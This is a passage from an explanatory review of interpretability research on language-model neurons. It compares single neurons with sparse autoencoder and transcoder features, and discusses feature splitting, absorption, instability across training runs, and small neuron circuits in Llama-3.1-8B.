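where the sum includes only the neurons that the router selects, and gᵢ is the router's score for neuron i. The router selects eight neurons at a time from a large pool, and the larger models do this in 16 separate pools per layer. To avoid scoring every neuron, it identifies each one by a pair of entries from two short lists. For a pool of 10,000 neurons, it needs only 200 scores.

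Without an activation function, stacked linear layers would normally be equivalent to one linear calculation. That doesn't happen here because the selection of neurons varies from token to token. Adding an activation function to a 1.2-billion-parameter model made it worse, raising perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1, depending on the function.

Schug compared the new layer with ordinary MLPs, gated neurons and two kinds of mixture-of-experts layer, using the same amount of compute for every model. The new layer improved the models' predictions across four compute budgets. But it has more parameters for the same compute, and current hardware is not well suited to such scattered calculations, so it may still take longer to train. The trade-off is still very different from that of weight-sparse models, because here extreme sparsity came with better predictions per unit of compute.

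There is much less evidence that this design is easier to interpret. Schug trained a four-layer version on TinyStories and recorded which neurons the router selected, and with what scores, for each token in 128 unseen stories. Similar selections often went with similar words. Names formed a cluster near pronouns, and "is" and "were" were close together. The selection for "dog" was close to those for "cat", "bunny" and "mouse", but the nearest matches for "wore" had no obvious connection to it.

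Schug also tested whether the selections affect what the model predicts. The prompts were phrases such as "The turtle was", which the stories often complete with "slow". Replacing the selection with one from a prompt about a different noun moved the prediction towards that noun's adjective. The effect was moderate, and larger when Schug made the replacement at the noun than at "was".

All these tests concern groups of neurons. Schug did not check whether any single neuron has a clear meaning, or whether the active neurons in an ordinary model would form similar clusters. Those neurons might, because words like "he" and "she" already have similar embeddings before they reach any neuron. The design shows that a model can predict text well with few neurons active and no activation function on any of them, but it does not show that the model's individual neurons are easier to describe than ordinary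 ones.

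## Is the single neuron the right unit to study?

If a model stores each feature as a combination of neurons, even a good description of one neuron will mix several features. Much of the field has therefore studied combinations of neurons since 2023, mostly with sparse autoencoders. Some researchers have recently returned to single neurons, partly because autoencoders have problems too.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

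Let x be the list of a layer's activations at one token. The autoencoder first calculates an activation for each of its learned features:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · (x − b) + c_i)

It then tries to rebuild x from these activations:

x̂ = b + Σ f_i · d_i

The vectors e_i, d_i and b have one entry per neuron, and c_i is a single number. The vector d_i, which has length 1, is the feature's direction. Its entries show how much each neuron contributes to the feature. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

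loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · Σ f_i

The first term of the autoencoder's training loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, so the loss is lowest when the autoencoder can accurately reconstruct the activations at each token from a few features.

The four-neuron code from the section on superposition shows why the autoencoder can recover hidden features. French text switches on neurons 1 and 2, so x is (1, 1, 0, 0). The autoencoder could rebuild this exactly with two learned features, one for each neuron, at a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. It could also rebuild it exactly with one feature that points along both neurons, (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), at an activation of 1.41. Training penalizes total activation, so it pushes the autoencoder toward a single feature for French.

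### 512 neurons as 4,096 features

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations from their one-layer model and mainly studied an autoencoder with 4,096 features. They set aside 168 features that never fired on 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million.

To compare the remaining features with neurons without relying only on top examples, the researchers divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. One researcher then scored the intervals without knowing which units were neurons. The score reflected how specific the explanation was, how confident the rater felt, and how well the examples and logit weights fit the explanation. The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

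They also ran OpenAI's explain-and-predict method with Claude, Anthropic's language model, on text drawn partly from the whole range of activations. Claude's predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. In another test, Claude used each description to judge whether the unit promotes a given token.

| | Neurons | Learned features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median human rating (above 8 is "quite interpretable") | 0 | 12 |
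| Correct guesses about promoted tokens (chance is 50%) | 58% | 74% |
| Median correlation with the best match in a second model | 0.46 | 0.72 |

A rating of 0 means that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis. This result is much worse than the 35% pass rate for neurons in Elhage and colleagues' two-minute test, but that test used only strong firings. The ratings here came from one person, who was also an author. Still, the automated tests support the same conclusion, and the last row of the table involves no judgement about meaning.

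The features could have reflected patterns in the text rather than anything the model had learned. To check, the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the resulting activations. Many of the new features fired on single tokens, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others.

The Arabic feature shows how little a learned feature can resemble any single neuron. Its direction has 27 entries with a magnitude of at least 0.1, and the three largest are negative. Arabic text therefore shows up partly as lower activity in certain neurons, which a list of the examples that activate each neuron most would not reveal. When Neel Nanda repeated the work on another one-layer model, about 4% of the features each corresponded largely to a single neuron, and another 4% each corresponded largely to between two and ten neurons. The remaining 92% were each spread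 over many neurons.

Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model, reached a similar conclusion. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) compares 100 random features with 100 random neurons and finds the features significantly more interpretable. The researchers also took a random set of features, looked up the neuron whose activations best matched each feature, and found almost no resemblance in meaning.

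### One neuron, 475 features

Anders (2024), in *How polysemantic can one neuron be?*, studied a two-layer TinyStories model with 33 million parameters, using an autoencoder with 32,768 features for the model's second MLP block. For each feature, Anders found the neuron with the largest entry in the feature's direction. Most neurons had the largest entry for only a handful of features, but neuron 703 had it for 475.

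Anders read the top examples for about 150 of these features. Some fire in "Once upon a time", some fire in the text leading up to an exclamation mark, and others respond to verbs ending in "-ing" or to objects in a fixed context. The features that pointed most strongly at neuron 703 were harder to interpret than those in which it played a small part.

Neuron 703 can have the largest entry in 475 feature directions without having 475 meanings, because the largest entry can still be small. If a feature's entry for neuron 703 is 0.3 and all its other entries are smaller, the neuron accounts for only 0.3², or 9%, of the direction's squared length. Bricken and colleagues also warn that neurons can differ in scale. A neuron with unusually large activations could have large entries in many directions simply because reconstructing those activations requires them. Several of the 475 features also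 cover nearly the same story openings, so the count depends on how finely the autoencoder divides similar text into features.

### The trouble with learned features

An autoencoder's output only approximates the original activations. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations with the rebuilt ones, the loss increased by 21% of the amount it increased when they removed the MLP block's contribution. In Anders's model, the loss rose 25% with the rebuilt activations and 115% with the contribution removed, a ratio of about 22%. In both models, the learned features missed roughly a fifth of what the block contributes. Bricken and colleagues' largest autoencoder, with 131,072 features, reduced this to 5.5%.

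A larger autoencoder can find features that a smaller one missed, but it can also split one feature into several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 text in an autoencoder with 512 features. In one with 4,096, they found three, for letters, for digits, and for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. One of their larger autoencoders had over a hundred features that mainly respond to "the" in different contexts. This feature splitting makes it hard to say how many features a model has.

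Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied feature splitting in GPT-2 small using eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, one at a time. Some reduced the smaller autoencoder's error by adding information it had missed. Others increased the error because they duplicated features it already had.

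Some features in the larger autoencoders were also mixtures of several features in the smaller ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six features, one for each colour and shape, can describe any coloured shape using two active features. With nine features, one for each combination, it needs only one active feature. The sparsity penalty therefore favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square". When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that the right autoencoder size depends on the task and is a subjective choice.

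The penalty can also make a feature that looks clean miss some of the tokens it should fire on. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that detects tokens starting with "S" with an F1 of 0.81 but doesn't fire on "short". A separate feature for "short" fires instead, and its direction includes a little of the "starts with S" direction. When they removed that part, the "short" feature stopped helping the model name the word's first letter.

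They call this absorption, and the arithmetic is the same as in the French example. Rebuilding "short" from two features at right angles, "starts with S" and "short", gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Using a single feature that points along both gives a penalty of 1.41. The general "starts with S" feature can then be inactive on "short" with no loss of accuracy. In the French example, the lower penalty led the autoencoder to a real feature, but here it damages one. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause in a toy model with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds released by other groups.

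A description based on top examples would miss these gaps, which follow no rule that someone reading about words and letters would guess.

Finally, the features depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one MLP block of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order. Only 42% of the 32,768 features had a close counterpart in the other autoencoder. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one of them were missing from the other eight. Two runs of a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Some of the unmatched features had very good descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Each run therefore probably leaves out features that a researcher would want to know about.

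Runs share more features in some other set-ups. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the penalty in the loss above than with TopK, a newer method that keeps a fixed number of features active. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2. A feature from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time, under a looser test that compared only the directions d_i. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none.

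The unstable features mattered less to the model's predictions. Removing them did little damage, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. The unstable features often responded to word fragments and other surface forms. But as a group they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run. The autoencoders seem to have learned different axes for the same space, which is the problem that a privileged basis is supposed to avoid.

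### A circuit of 200 neurons

Neurons don't have these problems. Everyone who studies Pythia-70M studies the same 12,288 neurons, and using them introduces no reconstruction error. The objection has been that too many neurons take part in everything the model does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using a standard task in which the verb has to agree with the subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has".

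They wanted the smallest set of neurons, or circuit, that could do this in Llama-3.1-8B. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences that differed in the number of the subject to find a circuit, and 40 new pairs to test it. Let m be the logit of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one. They measured

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m in the full model − m with no neurons)

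"Only the circuit" means that every neuron outside the circuit is fixed at its average activation, and "no neurons" means that every neuron is. They also ran the reverse test, fixing the circuit's neurons at their averages and leaving the others alone. They call the same fraction, computed for this test, completeness, and lower is better. Suppose m is 6 in the full model, 1 with no neurons, 5.5 with only the circuit and 1.5 with everything except the circuit. Faithfulness is then (5.5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.9, and completeness is (1.5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.1. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

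Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues point out that these comparisons usually used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, after the output weights have mixed all the neurons together. Those coordinates have no privileged basis. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, so most of the neurons' apparent disadvantage came from measuring the block's output.

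The rest came from how researchers chose the neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has too many to ablate one by one for every task, so researchers estimate each neuron's effect from gradients. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value in one sentence of the pair (a′) to its value in the other (a):

score = (a − a′) · average gradient of m along the way

This needs a separate calculation for each step, and the estimates are noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which needs only one calculation. RelP computes the gradient while holding some of the model's nonlinear parts constant at their values for the current text. These parts are the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step and the sigmoid inside Swish.

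Gated neurons need one more correction because they multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. If those numbers are 2x and 3x, the product is 6x². At x = 1 the product is 6 but the gradient is 12, so multiplying the gradient by the input counts the effect twice. RelP therefore halves the gradient. These changes affect only which neurons are chosen, and Arora and colleagues tested every circuit in the unmodified model.

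With RelP, about 200 neurons, or roughly 0.04% of the neurons in the model, gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. Autoencoder features did no better. The result for neurons is strong evidence that a behaviour can depend on a small share of them. However, they aren't the whole mechanism, since the attention heads worked normally throughout. The test sentences also all followed a few templates.

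### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced a task with an intermediate step. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. Earlier work had found these steps in another model by using learned features. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, 257 neurons had a large enough effect to be included. The researchers used Choi and colleagues' automatic descriptions to pick out 23 with meaningful roles, and sorted them into six groups: Dallas, Texas, states, capitals, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

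They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "states", and the changes made sense. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions of this type. By contrast, no single neuron changed an answer in the tests of OpenAI's descriptions in GPT-2 XL.

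The account of the circuit is less complete than the account of the agreement task. The researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions fit, but 234 others also affect the answer. They had already excluded 12 neurons that were active on every task. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Why a small circuit can have unclear neurons

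Bricken and colleagues asked what a neuron does across all kinds of text, while Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons one task requires, so their results can differ without contradicting each other.

Suppose a task for the four-neuron code depends only on whether a text is in French, and its texts contain none of the other five features. Neurons 1 and 2 then form a perfect circuit for the task. They also respond to other features, but testing them on these texts can't reveal that. Similarly, testing on sentences about secretaries and cars can't reveal what else the 200 agreement neurons do.

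Some of the circuits contain neurons of this kind. Arora and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B solve 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons that affect the answer only when the sum ends in a particular digit. One neuron in layer 21 separates sums ending in 1 from all others almost perfectly (AUC 0.999), but its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists. Either the description is wrong or the neuron has at least two functions, and its role in addition is real either way. In the agreement circuit, one neuron activates negatively on English plural subjects and seems to activate positively on Spanish and Portuguese verbs for "can".

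A circuit can therefore be small and useful even if its neurons are polysemantic. A researcher who only wants to explain how the model handles plurals can describe what each neuron contributes on sentences with plurals and ignore what it does on other text. That description isn't enough to predict what will happen on other text, for example after someone edits one of the neurons.

### Learned features that are really neurons

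The two approaches also overlap more than the early work suggested. Much of the evidence comes from transcoders, a relative of the autoencoder. A transcoder receives an MLP block's input and tries to produce its output, so it replaces the block instead of rewriting its activations. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed them because autoencoder features usually involve many neurons, which makes it hard to trace one feature's effect on another through an MLP block. With transcoders, the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token is simply

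effect = activation of the earlier feature · (its output vector · the later feature's input vector)

The part in brackets is the same for every text. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, a reader found a pattern in the top examples of 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

Korznikov and colleagues could check both methods against a known answer, because in their sparse TinyStories model each MLP output is an exact sum of the output vectors of the active neurons. The transcoder's vectors matched the true ones about 53% better than the autoencoder's, judged by average cosine similarity. So when the neurons are the true units, the choice of method strongly affects whether researchers recover them.

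Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Many of the features were copies of single neurons, with input and output vectors that closely matched the neuron's. These copies make up a small part of most transcoders, but they fire so often that they account for more than half of all feature activations in late layers. They are also the features most likely to reappear when a transcoder is retrained from different random starting weights. In one pair of transcoders with about 32,000 features each, 9,800 features appeared in both, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons.

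Each copy fires only about a third as often as its neuron, which suggests it captures the neuron's stronger firings. This fits their finding that neurons were about as easy to tell apart by their examples as transcoder features were when they used only top activations, but did noticeably worse when they sampled the whole range. Ye and colleagues had already found that neurons could match learned features on standard benchmarks if one kept only their strongest activations. Bricken and colleagues' low ratings and these more favourable results may therefore describe different parts of the same neurons' activation ranges.

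However, not every learned feature is a copy of a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found the learned feature and the neuron that best detected each one. The feature's top example contained the phrase 76% of the time, while the neuron's almost never did. The best neurons still separated the phrases from other text very well, as with "social security" in Pythia. The researchers also found that Gemma 3 4B represents "red" with three polysemantic neurons, and that the transcoder combined neurons into a clean "red" feature. They are unsure how much the model itself uses such combinations.

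### What nobody has shown in small models

The evidence against studying single neurons comes largely from small models. Bricken and colleagues' ratings, Nanda's replication and the 475 features all come from models with one or two layers. Much larger models provide the evidence for neurons. Arora and colleagues' smallest model is Gemma-2-2B, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's has 1 billion parameters. These larger models all have gated neurons, unlike GPT-2 and Pythia.

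There are reasons to expect small models to do worse. They have fewer neurons to divide the work between, and Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may let a model represent more features while keeping its activations sparse. Copies of neurons in transcoders are also rare in early layers and become common only about halfway through a model, so a one-layer model may have few of them.

There is a little evidence in favor of studying single neurons. In Anders's TinyStories model, some features lay mostly along one neuron or a few, and all of those fired on at least one token in 1,000. In the larger models, the features that closely match single neurons are also the ones that fire often. Nanda's 4% counts every feature equally, so it may understate their share of the layer's activity.

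Pythia-70M would be a good place to find out. Solinsky and Pakhomov used autoencoder features to study "is" and "are" in that model, but a researcher could use nearly the same sentences to search for a circuit of neurons with RelP. A circuit of 200 neurons, as in Llama, would be 1.6% of the model's neurons. At two minutes per neuron, one person could read the top examples for all 200 in a day.
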